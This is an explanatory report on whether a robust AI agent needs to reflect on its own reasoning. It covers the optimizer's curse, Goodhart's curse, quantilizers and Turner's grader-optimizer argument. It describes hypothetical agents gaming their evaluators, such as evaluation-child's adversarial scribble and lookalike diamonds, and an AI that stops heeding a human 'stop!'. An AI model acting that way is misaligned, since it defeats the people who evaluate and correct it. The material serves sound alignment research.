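# Does a robust agent need to reflect on its own reasoning?

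## What reflective reasoning, blind selection and robustness mean

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers in the field disagree about whether an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring something about, must reason about its own reasoning to behave well. Some think that an agent that simply takes the highest-scoring option will end up exploiting the mistakes in its own scoring, and perhaps would not work at all. Others reply that self-examination protects whatever goal the agent already has, good or bad, or that engineers can get the same protection by simpler means.

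Much of the argument uses an imaginary agent whose job is to make diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and a complicated world. He chose diamond because it has a fairly precise physical definition. The article *ontology identification*, on the same puzzle, measures the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, which can be counted without deciding what makes a good life.

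### An agent that makes diamonds

Later discussions mostly drop the vast computer and imagine training instead. Engineers put a neural network in control of a robot and reward it whenever the robot reaches a diamond, and training strengthens whatever in the network led to the reward. What the network picks up this way need not match the chemist's definition. *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* lists some things that might turn up: goals about glittering things, about stones cut in stylized ways, or about being close to diamonds as opposed to there being any. (Shard theory, the target of that critique, treats an agent's values as many small influences on its decisions, which past rewards have built up.)

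Suppose, though, that training went fairly well. The agent can tell a diamond from glass, quartz or gravel, and its idea of a diamond is right in ordinary cases but wrong in a few rare ones. One kind of stone, absent from training, qualifies as diamond under the agent's values but not under the engineers'. This report calls such a stone a *lookalike*; some participants in the debate call it a "Liemond". Suppose also that lookalikes take far fewer resources to make than diamonds.

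The agent's *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps its situation to an action. A policy can be a simple reflex, such as moving towards a diamond whenever one is in view. A *plan* is a course of action that the agent represents before acting, such as buying a press and squeezing graphite in it. An agent that plans needs a *plan generator*, which proposes plans, and an *evaluator*, which scores them. Usually it also has a model of the world, which predicts what each plan would lead to so that the evaluator can score it. Proposing, predicting, scoring and acting together make up a policy, since they take the agent from a situation to an action. The evaluator, which many writers call a "grader", can be part of the agent's network or a person outside it who scores the plans.

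In a hypothetical example, the honest plan uses a month's budget to make 1,000 diamonds, and the evaluator scores it at 1,000. The lookalike plan uses the same budget to make 50,000 lookalikes and no diamonds, and the evaluator scores it at 50,000. An agent that chooses by score alone will pick the lookalike plan, even if the evaluator is accurate on nearly every plan the engineers thought to try. The evaluator's flaw does no harm if the plan generator never proposes making lookalikes.

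The flaw is also narrower than it may sound. If the agent considers a plan to rewrite its own memory so that it remembers a full vault, the world model predicts an empty vault. The plan therefore scores zero, and the agent rejects it without any special insight into itself.

Two agents with the same evaluator can have different aims. A *grader-optimizer* ultimately aims for a high score. It values diamonds only as a way to raise the score, so a trick that raises the score without producing any diamonds serves it equally well. A *values-executor* bases its decisions on the diamonds. It may use scores to compare plans, but a high score is not its aim, just as a person might rate five ways of spending an afternoon with her brother without wanting a high rating for its own sake. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters when the values-executor's concept of a diamond is flawed.

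### Blind selection, outside the agent and inside it

*Blind selection* means choosing the plan or policy with the best score without asking whether the score can be trusted. Write S(p) for the score of plan p, V(p) for the number of real diamonds it would yield, and e(p) for the evaluator's error. Then

S(p) = V(p) + e(p),

and an agent that picks the plan with the largest S gives a unit of error exactly the same weight as a diamond. In the example above, the winning plan's score is all error. Statisticians know a general version of this as the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the best-scoring option to be one whose score is too high.

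When the agent blindly selects among its own plans, it does so at run time, each time it has something to decide. The risk depends a good deal on how many plans it searches. An agent that blindly picks the best of five everyday plans will rarely come to much harm, because none of the five is likely to contain a large error. But an agent that could blindly pick the best of all possible plans would be certain to find the lookalike plan if that plan had the top score.

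An outside process can also select blindly, and what it selects is a policy. Natural selection does this when organisms with some inherited ways of behaving leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, does it by nudging the network's internal numbers in whichever direction improves a measured score. Neither process involves any check on whether the score measures the right thing. ("Policy selection" also has a technical sense in decision theory, where abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has an agent fix early in its reasoning how it will use conclusions it reaches later.)

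A blind process can produce an agent that does not choose blindly. Natural selection involves no reasoning, yet it produced people, who can doubt their own judgements. Conversely, a programmer could think carefully and then write, by hand, an agent that takes the top-scoring plan without questioning it.

Still, selection from outside an agent can shape what happens inside it. A common design trains one network, the actor, on scores from another, the critic. If the critic overrates blue diamonds, training will push the actor harder towards blue diamonds than towards white ones. If the trained agent then finds some blue paint, a clever enough actor might start painting its diamonds, even though it never inspected the critic or looked for a flaw in it. Or it might not, since training never rewarded painting and perhaps nothing in the actor inclines it to paint. Much of the dispute rests on guesses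 about what agents would do in cases like this.

### Degrees of reflection

*Reflection* is reasoning about one's own reasoning, including which thoughts to pursue and which judgements to trust. Many sources call it "metacognition". In *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, the philosopher Ambardekar (2024) describes it as a capacity to double-check our unreflective responses to the world. His example is someone who seems to see a cat and then remembers that he is in a museum of illusions. The cat looks the same, but he now has a reason to trust its appearance less.

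Ambardekar also counts a juror as reflecting when he asks whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict, even though he is thinking about the evidence and not about his own mind. Under this broad definition, a machine that checks whether a bright camera reading is good evidence of a diamond is reflecting, and it doesn't need a model of itself to do so.

Reflection can usefully be treated as a matter of degree. At the modest end, an agent estimates its own error by putting a margin around each score and giving less weight to a high score for a stone unlike any in its training. A fixed formula can do this without deliberation, and whether to call that reflection is partly a matter of taste. But anyone who holds that agents need reflection should say whether such a formula would be enough.

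Deciding what to think about next requires more of an agent. The agent has to consider the consequences of a line of thought and be able to reject it. Suppose it could pay someone to write the most convincing diamond-making plan possible. It predicts that a search for convincing plans will mostly turn up persuasive writing, so it studies geology instead. The misleading plan never reaches the evaluator, so the evaluator doesn't have to detect that it is misleading. To make this choice, the agent needs at least a rough idea of its own weaknesses.

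The most demanding degree is *value reflection*, in which the agent examines its own goals and may revise them. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that learned about atoms before nuclei and then discovers that some carbon atoms carry two extra neutrons. This carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more, and the agent must decide whether a crystal of it counts as diamond. More measurement won't help, because the agent already has the relevant facts. The article compares this to the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to human ones in architecture but have smaller frontal cortexes. Knowing the anatomy perfectly would not settle that question either.

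An agent might choose its thoughts very well but never examine its goals. It would refuse, for sound reasons, to commission the persuasive plan, but it could still fill its vault with lookalikes.

The older puzzle was designed to leave out most of this, to see what difficulty remained without the problems of self-reference. Its "unreflective diamond maximizer" has unlimited computing power, so it never has to ration its thinking. It runs on a processor separate from the world it acts on, and it meets no other agents like itself.

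### Robustness, and whose standard counts

*Robustness* means continuing to behave as intended when conditions differ from those of training or design. Ordinary robustness is robustness to changes that nobody arranged to cause trouble. For example, a diamond-making robot may have to cope with dim light, wet ore or a mine on another continent.

*Adversarial robustness* is robustness against inputs that someone or something has searched for because they cause failure. Suppose the agent misjudges one stone in a million. Over a thousand stones taken at random from the mine, the chance that it makes a mistake is about one in a thousand, which most engineers would accept. The same error rate gives almost no protection against a forger who can show the agent stone after stone until it accepts a fake, and then make copies of that fake.

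A search for weak points in an agent's values can happen without an enemy. Soviet factory managers who met their production targets in useless ways often did so just because it was the easiest way to meet the targets as written. A plan generator that searches for high scores can likewise find plans that score well without being good, even if nothing in the system is malicious. Whether an agent's own planning has to work this way is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate. If it does, the agent's values must withstand an intensive search for their weak points. If the agent looks for diamonds rather than for whatever scores highest, ordinary robustness might be enough.

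Whether an outcome counts as a failure still depends on whose standard is used. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) tells the King Midas story with a genie. The king wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and the genie grants the wish literally, so his food, water and daughter turn to gold too. This outcome is a failure by the king's standard, even though it matches the wording of his wish.

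The lookalikes can arise in two ways. In the first, the agent wants real diamonds and mistakes a forged stone for one. If it sees the laboratory report, it throws the stone away. The agent and the engineers agree that this was a mistake, and an agent that thinks about its own weak spots has good reason to guard against such mistakes in advance. In the second, the lookalikes satisfy the agent's values. It reads the same report and keeps making them, because nothing in the report is relevant to what it wants. Only the engineers consider this a failure. Double-checking its judgements won't change the agent's mind, though value reflection conceivably might. The two agents may behave alike until they see the report, so the difference is hard to test for.

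Being robust is also different from being safe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, points out that a system with good aims is not necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it. The paper is more concerned about weaknesses in the machine learning systems that engineers use to train or check the main one, because they can affect what the main system ends up aiming at. In the diamond example, a robot that occasionally accepts a forgery is a nuisance, but a faulty evaluator during training could produce a robot that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

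### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that a robust agent needs reflection may have any of these in mind:

1. An agent without reflection would not work.
2. An agent without reflection would work, but it would not be robust.
3. Reflection makes an agent safe for others.

These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. The claim that an unreflective agent would not work is about competence, so a single capable unreflective agent would refute it. People usually believe it because there are far too many possible plans to search without some choice about what to think about. Philosophers have a similar dispute about belief. Some hold that rational belief requires the capacity to reflect on one's reasons. Their opponents, as Ambardekar recounts, cite the squirrel, which responds rationally to seeing an acorn without having that capacity.

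The claim about robustness could be true even if unreflective agents turn out to be very capable. It is a comparative claim, so testing it requires specifying the changes in conditions, the degree of reflection, and the alternative to reflection. An agent with no safeguards is a poor comparison if a fixed discount on suspiciously high scores would have been enough.

Whether an agent is safe for others depends on its goals, and neither competence nor robustness guarantees safe ones. An agent that wants only diamonds might detect every forgery, avoid every thought that could mislead it, and keep its goal intact for centuries. It might also destroy a city to make diamonds from the carbon.

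## Before 2022: how picking the best score favours errors, and remedies without reflection

Executives often distrust the final figure in a careful investment analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) argued that some distrust is reasonable even if the analysts are honest and their methods sound. Each estimate may be right on average, but the estimate for the chosen option will still be too high on average, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. The same applies to an agent that picks the plan with the highest score S = V + e.

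### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has N plans with true values V₁ to V_N, and each score is unbiased: averaged over all the errors the evaluator might make, it equals the plan's true value. The highest score can never be lower than the score of the truly best plan. So on average it is at least as high as that plan's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of whatever plan the agent picks:

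E[highest score] ≥ highest true value ≥ E[true value of the chosen plan].

The agent expects the left-hand quantity and gets the right-hand one. The two are equal only if the truly best plan wins every time.

Smith and Winkler call the gap the expected disappointment. Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options, each worth zero. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest score averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment because every option is worth zero. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

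The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 at one standard deviation because of a simulation mistake, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

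Disappointment does no harm by itself. If all three options are worth zero, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. The curse matters when it changes which plan the agent picks, or when the agent risks something because it trusts the inflated estimate.

### How much of a high score is real

Now suppose that true values vary too, and that the true value V and the error e are independent standard normals. Since V and e have the same distribution, each has an expected value of s/2 for a plan that scores s. The scores have a variance of 2, so the best of N scores averages √2 × m, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normals. The true value of that plan averages half as much, m/√2. With a thousand plans, m is about 3.24, so on average the agent expects about 4.6 and gets about 2.3.

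The agent has still done well. Half of its winning score was error, but the rest was real, and a wider search would have found it a better plan. Picking the highest score is the right rule in this case, and the agent only needs to halve that score to estimate the plan's real value.

That result depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the chance of an error larger than t is instead about 1/t² for large t, one error in a million is above 1,000. Among a million plans, the largest error is then typically around 1,000 and the second largest around 700, while nearly all the true values lie between −5 and 5. The plan with the largest error therefore gets the highest score almost regardless of its true value, so choosing it is little better than picking a plan at random.

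| Plans considered | Expected true value of the winner, normal errors | Expected error of the winner, normal errors | Expected true value of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | under 0.01 |

(The last column uses a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, stretched by √2.)

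More search always helps when errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, it helps only up to about ten plans, and beyond that the agent would do better to search less. The effect depends on whether the errors or the true values have the heavier tail. If both had the same heavy tail, an enormous score would be genuine about half the time, and a long search would help a lot.

The diamond-making agent looks more like the bad case. Its budget and the supply of carbon limit how many diamonds it can make, but nothing similar limits how wrong its evaluator can be about a kind of stone it has never evaluated. This is a guess, though, and it may not hold for every evaluator.

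Uneven reliability leads to bad choices even without heavy tails. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article from Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions whose values the agent estimates without bias. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because at least one of them will usually have an estimate far above $12.

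### From noise to mistaken goals

The errors discussed so far have been noise, but in AI alignment the worry is usually about a mistake in the goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, giving them good reason to write long programs.

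Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse. Let V be what people actually value and U be an AI system's measure of it. A powerful search for high U tends to find options where U exceeds V, even if U is a good guide to V for most options. The search doesn't have to aim for these errors, because very high values of U are more common where U is wrong. A more capable system considers more options, so it can find smaller mistakes in U.

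In a comment on the article, Sören Mind (2017) linked this to adversarial examples in neural networks. If U is a network's estimate of some high-level feature of the world, an agent that changes the world to raise U is solving the same problem as someone who crafts an image to fool a classifier. On that view, an agent that searches hard enough needs adversarial robustness against its own search.

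According to the article, nobody had convincingly written out the conditions under which the curse applies, and the case of two normals is one of the article's own counterexamples. The article also gives the example of smiles. Truly happy people would smile more than people do now, so maximizing happiness would increase the number of smiles. But maximizing smiles might produce tiny molecular smiley faces and no happiness. So even if pursuing a goal raises some measure, maximizing that measure may not achieve the goal.

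### Discounting high scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to mark scores down before choosing. The agent starts with a *prior*, a view of how good plans usually are before it looks at any scores. If true values have mean M and variance τ², the evaluator's errors have variance σ², and both are normal, then Bayes' rule gives

corrected score = M + (S − M) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The correction hardly changes a precise score but moves a noisy one most of the way back to M. If all the scores are equally noisy, their order stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice but expects less from it. If some are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice.

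A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is marked with an estimate of how many coins it holds, and the error is the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box have one side, so its estimate of 50 is exact. The dice for the other nine have twenty sides, and the estimates on those boxes are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine hold 45 coins, so picking the box with the highest estimate, 60, yields fewer coins than picking the first box.

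The agent can work most of this out without opening a box. The nine noisy estimates average 48.6 and vary about as much as they would from the dice alone, so there is little sign that the boxes differ. The formula lowers the 60 to about 49, so the agent takes the 50. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis, an ordinary statistical tool, uses a group of estimates in this way to learn how much the options really vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that its author published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler, and that almost no one noticed.

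With heavy-tailed errors the discount gets much steeper, and it can reverse the ranking of the plans. In the example with a 1/t² tail, a plan scoring between 3 and 4 has an expected true value of about 0.7, while a plan scoring 1,000 has an expected true value of about 0.003. An agent that knew how its errors were distributed would reject the second plan because its score was too high.

Another commenter asked whether the corrected scores have the same problem. They don't if the prior and the error variances are right. Each corrected score is then the plan's average true value given all the scores the agent has seen. The agent picks a plan using only those scores, so picking adds no further bias, and on average the agent gets what it expects.

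*Goodhart's Curse* objects that the correction assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of variance, and that a wide search will find any large flaw in them. Even a flaw that affects one plan in a thousand can be enough to defeat the correction. Suppose an agent is choosing among a million plans whose true values are standard normal, and it believes the errors in its scores all have a standard deviation of 1. It is right about 999,000 of the plans, but for the other thousand the standard deviation is really 10. The best score among the ordinary plans will be about 6.9, which the agent correctly halves to 3.4. The best score among the other thousand will be about 33. The agent halves that to 16, picks the plan, and gets 0.3 on average. Without those thousand plans, it would have picked the best ordinary one and got about 3.4 on average, roughly ten times as much.

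More learning doesn't necessarily close the gap between an AI system's goal and what people value. The article distinguishes people's true values V, a formal target T that is the designers' best attempt to define V, and the system's current estimate U of T. Suppose T defines human values by some fact about human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it is unsure of T and treats a shouted "stop!" as evidence about it. Later it scans a brain and becomes certain. If T was badly written, feeding people heroin may turn out to satisfy it best, and the system will no longer treat "stop!" as information. Its caution came from its uncertainty about T, which learning removed without bringing T any closer to V.

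Making the system permanently unsure creates other problems. If no evidence could ever settle what T is, human protests aren't evidence either, and the system has no reason to listen to them. If it is cautious enough never to underestimate a gap, it may never act. Programmers frustrated by this may turn off the caution in cases that look safe, and the search will then find cases that look safe but aren't.

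### Whether a discount is already reflection

The Bayesian correction doesn't seem to require reflection, since a spreadsheet can apply one by halving a column of numbers. One commenter under Muehlhauser's post did describe the correction in reflective terms, as "updating on whether I actually occupy the epistemic state that I think I occupy".

Whether using error variances involves reflection depends largely on where they come from. In the coin example, they are printed on the boxes. If engineers test an evaluator on a thousand stones and write the result into the program, the engineers have examined the evaluator and the agent only applies their result. An agent that notices from its own record that it misjudges blue stones, and widens its margin for them, has at least a crude model of its own reliability, which is a modest form of reflection.

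Another comment goes further, recommending that a planner spend its extra measurements on the options that look best and try to prove them worse than they seem. Such a planner directs its attention according to its doubts, but even this needs no deliberation, because simple search algorithms also use a formula to concentrate their measurements on promising options.

The correction protects the agent from errors whose size it has estimated roughly correctly. It doesn't protect the agent from the thousand plans in the example above, because the agent doesn't know that anything is wrong with them. To help, deeper reflection would have to spot such plans or keep the agent from searching among them. An agent's picture of its own weaknesses is also an estimate, and could have flaws that a search would find.

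### Planning for the worst evaluator

Other remedies do not require the agent to have self-knowledge. In worst-case or *minimax* choice, the agent scores each plan with several evaluators and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose evaluator A accepts lookalikes and evaluator B rejects them. The plan to make 50,000 lookalikes scores 50,000 with A and zero with B, so its lowest score is zero. The honest plan scores 1,000 with both, so the agent chooses it. If at least one evaluator is exactly right, the chosen plan is worth at least its lowest score, even if the agent doesn't know which evaluator that is.

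The drawback is that one overly pessimistic evaluator can block a good action. Suppose a new press would make 3,000 diamonds and the old method makes 1,000. A scores the press at 3,000, but B gives unfamiliar machines low scores and puts it at 800, so the agent keeps the old method and makes 2,000 fewer diamonds. If an evaluator predicts catastrophe from every action, the agent does nothing. *Goodhart's Curse* raises this worry about any system that guards against a range of possible values broad enough to include something like the true ones.

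Minimax also depends on the evaluators not sharing a flaw. If three evaluators each wrongly pass one plan in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly pass only one plan in a billion. But evaluators trained on the same photographs may well all pass the same fakes, and a wide search for the highest minimum score will find them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit a search. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarizes the paper she presented the following year. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, written γ, over actions that are fairly safe to take at random. One candidate is the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by their likelihood. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction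 q. With q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

Its guarantee is easy to prove. An action in the top fraction has its probability multiplied by 1/q, and every other action has its probability cut to zero. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.) So no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. Let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

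Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ.

Suppose a person acting normally would cause a certain disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most one time in 10,000, and it reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause the disaster every time if a disastrous action had the top score. The quantilizer's limit holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or which actions cause it.

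The same bound applies to an agent that draws 100 plans from γ and takes the best, since a given plan is at most 100 times as likely to turn up in 100 draws as in one. This is one reason why choosing the best of a few everyday plans is fairly harmless.

Gentler forms of maximizing, such as maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, don't offer the same protection. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that an agent built this way still tends to settle on one fixed action, which might carry all of the hidden harm. The quantilizer prevents this by choosing at random. Taylor showed that no strategy that keeps harm within the factor 1/q has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

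MIRI's summary adds that quantilizing has an advantage over "satisficing", which means accepting any action that scores above some threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, since that would easily clear the threshold. A quantilizer is fairly unlikely to build one if doing so is very rare under γ.

All this reduces performance. With normal errors, a quantilizer that takes the top 1% gets an expected true value of about 1.9, against 3.4 for picking the best of a million plans. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, it gets about 0.2, which is poor but much better than the maximizer's 0.003. Taking the top 10% would raise this to a little over 0.5.

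Choosing q therefore requires some idea of how bad the hidden damage could be. Suppose ordinary plans do hidden damage worth 2 diamonds on average. With q = 0.01, the average damage is at most 200, so if the top 1% of plans score 1,500 on average, the engineers can expect at least 1,300. With q = 0.001, the average damage could reach 2,000, so an average score of 1,900 would not guarantee a net gain.

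According to Carey, the method works best if the score can leave out large harms but not large benefits, and if those harms are limited on average under the base distribution. If hidden harms are limited whatever the agent does, maximizing may be better. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey considered this last case a fair model of a fully general autonomous task, where an ordinary-looking action can have distant consequences.

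MIRI's summary describes a related weakness. If ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, the quantilizer multiplies a large harm and is not guaranteed to keep the benefits that normally offset it.

Repeated decisions also cause trouble. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps, and a person independently takes each with a chance of one in a hundred, so the person causes the disaster one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 might take all three with certainty, if each is the top-scoring option at its stage. Choosing the whole sequence at once would again limit the chance of disaster to one in 10,000, but someone would have to specify a base distribution over whole sequences.

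The encyclopaedia entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* raises a more basic objection, that mild optimization in general weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse without removing it. That is true, but the commenter asks for a finite limit on how far things can go wrong as the search becomes more powerful, and a quantilizer has one. Harm can't exceed 1/q times the base rate, however good the quantilizer is at ranking actions. Its safety depends on people choosing a good base distribution in advance.

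### The unreflective diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky left reflection out of his *unreflective diamond maximizer* for a different reason, which was to simplify the problem. In his full version, the diamond-making program runs on a physical computer inside the world it is changing, so it has to understand that an anvil dropped on that computer would end its work. It also has to keep its goal when it rewrites itself or builds other agents, and it may meet agents that can predict its choices. Even with immense computing power, it will be unsure of some mathematical facts, including facts about what programs like itself will do.

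The unreflective version, which runs on an unlimited computer outside the world, avoids all of these problems. Yudkowsky thought the main remaining difficulty was probably ontology identification, which means finding the diamonds in whatever model of physics the agent ends up with. He considered this unsolved but simpler than the full problem.

The setup also removes most of the errors that cause the optimizer's curse. An agent with unlimited computing power does not need rough estimates of a plan's value, and Yudkowsky stipulates a definition of diamond with no unforeseen maximum, meaning no strange arrangement of matter that fits the definition best without being what anyone would call diamond. If e(p) is zero for every plan, blind selection is harmless. A real agent has limited computing power and a learned idea of diamonds, so its e(p) is not zero. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner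 claimed that leaving out reflection makes the problem unsolvable.

"Unreflective" here means only that the agent doesn't have to reason about itself as a part of the world. It can still doubt its scores. The agent with the coin boxes, for example, discounts a noisy estimate without ever having to think about anvils.

### The robust agent of 2018

These proposals kept self-examination out of the agent, but *Being a Robust Agent* (Raemon, 2018) recommended that people do more of it. Raemon wrote the essay for readers of the forum LessWrong who wanted to make better decisions. It describes humans as by default a "kludgy bundle of impulses" who can nevertheless examine how they decide and work out better policies. It advises them to choose their goals and decision procedures consciously, understand how their own minds work, settle conflicts among their preferences, and allow for other agents,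 who may be allies, enemies or confused.

Robustness here means the ability to succeed at new challenges in complicated settings. Raemon and Ruby's short definition of "robust agents" likewise describes decision-makers who adapt to new circumstances because they have coherent values and procedures. Success means meeting the agent's own standard, although one hope in the essay is that people with clear decision procedures will find it easier to trust one another.

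According to the essay, following instinct or folk wisdom may be the most rational course if goals are simple, the social rules are clear and evolution prepared people for the situation. Deliberate procedures become useful when the environment changes, when a plan has no precedent, or when someone is trying to beat the common wisdom. A quantilizer has quite similar limits. Folk wisdom serves as a base distribution, and a person who picks the better options within it is reasonably safe as long as ordinary behaviour is. Where ordinary behaviour stops working, the base distribution contains few good plans, and they have to come from another source.

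*Being a Robust Agent* mostly offers its author's experience as evidence. Raemon warns that rebuilding decision-making from the ground up can leave a person worse off in the short run, and so advises securing a job, savings and friends first. Raemon had also seen people try to rebuild their decision theory from scratch and end up hurting themselves.

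## 2022: the argument that a reflective agent avoids fooling itself

Raemon advised people to examine their own thinking because it would help them succeed. In late 2022, Alex Turner made a stronger claim about machines. In three forum posts, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argued that an agent that can think about its own thinking will avoid plans that would fool it, whatever its goal. If he was right, engineers would not need an evaluator that withstands every plan a clever agent could invent. The severe form of the optimizer's curse would also be a design flaw that a better design could avoid.

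### Two children

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she has two unrealistic ways to change him. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first result "value-child", who is a values-executor, and the second "evaluation-child", who is a grader-optimizer.

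At first, the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother that predicts what each plan would lead to and scores it for effort and conduct, and he picks the plan with the highest total. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model slightly overrates plans that involve the gym teacher, and the boy starts spending more time at the gym. Years later, he understands her judgement well enough to look for its flaws directly. He finds that a certain scribble on a blackboard, together with a 63-degree tilt of the head, makes the model return a score of ten million, where a good day's work used to get eight or nine. After that, he has no reason to do any schoolwork. Value-child also grows cleverer and can make mistakes, but he has no use for the scribble because it involves no hard work.

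Evaluation-child never tampers with his mother's brain, and she doesn't need to exist. An agent could aim for the rating that Albert Einstein would give its plans if he thought about them for a while, and it could search for plans that would fool him. Turner objected to any design in which the trained agent's own aim is a high evaluation. He did not object to using scores in training, since engineers can reward a robot for touching diamonds without producing a robot that wants rewards.

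He thought this problem barely depended on the task. He expected a superintelligent agent to fool the evaluator even for goals far simpler than human welfare, such as petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, if the agent wanted the evaluation and had many real-world plans to choose from. He took this as a sign that the design causes the problem, rather than the complexity of human values. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He based these numbers on his judgement, not on experiments.

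A reader pointed out an exception. An evaluator could give a score of one to sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and zero to everything else. An agent that maximized this score would chew the gum that way, because it couldn't score higher by fooling the evaluator. Turner agreed, and narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have written down themselves. The narrower claim still covers most of what people would want a very capable agent to do.

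Turner also compared two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Neither wants exactly what an engineer means by "diamonds", but he expected both to keep making diamonds if they became superintelligent. He did not expect this of an agent that wants high diamond evaluations. That agent's goal also differs from the engineer's, so he concluded that the kind of difference matters. The person who wants white diamonds still has to make diamonds to be satisfied.

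### Values as influences on decisions

Turner uses shard theory's picture of values as many small influences on decisions to explain why value-child can manage with an imperfect idea of hard work. On this picture, a person's liking for candy consists of thousands of rules that past rewards have built up. For example, if she sees candy, she reaches for it; if she is hungry and could get some, she starts planning to; and if she hears the word "candy" while hungry, her mouth waters.

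She would still value candy if the rule about the watering mouth were removed, or if it applied at a lower level of hunger. But if someone replaced "candy" with "flower" in all the rules, she would start eating flowers. So her liking for candy can survive a good deal of damage as long as the central concept stays roughly intact and the rules apply often enough.

Turner called it a type error to speak of literally "maximizing" such a value, because a bundle of rules contains no number to maximize. In Turner's words, values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". Someone could look for the stimulus that makes her candy-related neurons fire fastest, but it would probably be something bizarre with no candy in it, and she doesn't want to find it.

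On this view, a value can go badly wrong in some situations without ruining everything. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he is in one particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself while he is somewhere else, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency. Charles Foster pointed out that context-dependent values also have a drawback, since an agent that learned to care about something in one setting may not care about it in another where the engineers need it to.

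Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that evaluators can tolerate damage too. An evaluator might compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average their grades, and it would work about as well with a few patterns missing. He was right, but surviving the loss of a few parts is a weak test for either design. A bundle of rules could pass it and still respond wrongly to some rare input. Turner therefore needed to explain why the agent won't go looking for that input, and his explanation was that the agent reflects on its own reasoning.

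### Choosing what to think about

In Turner's account, a reflective agent decides what to think about the same way it decides what to do. It uses its world model to predict what a line of thought would lead to, and its values favour or oppose that line of thought as they would any other action.

He illustrates this with value-child's first day at school under his new values. The boy's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, he will still be thinking about the game in maths class and will learn less. Because he now cares about learning, his mind looks for the cause of this predicted loss and identifies the conversation. He asks a classmate about problem three of the homework and walks away, noticing only a slight discomfort and a wish to leave. Reflection in this story is a mostly unconscious habit of managing future thoughts, and it involves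 much less than philosophical self-examination.

For the diamond-making agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce.
2. It could spend its time simulating powerful, deceitful minds that would trick it into overrating a plan, or it could work on better ways of making diamonds.
3. It predicts that listening to the deceitful minds would not lead to many diamonds.
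4. So it works on making diamonds.

As with the commissioned plan described earlier, the agent only has to predict in advance that the deception would go badly, which is much easier than seeing through it. Someone who can't resist a good salesman may still be able to stay out of the shop. This point is the best part of Turner's case.

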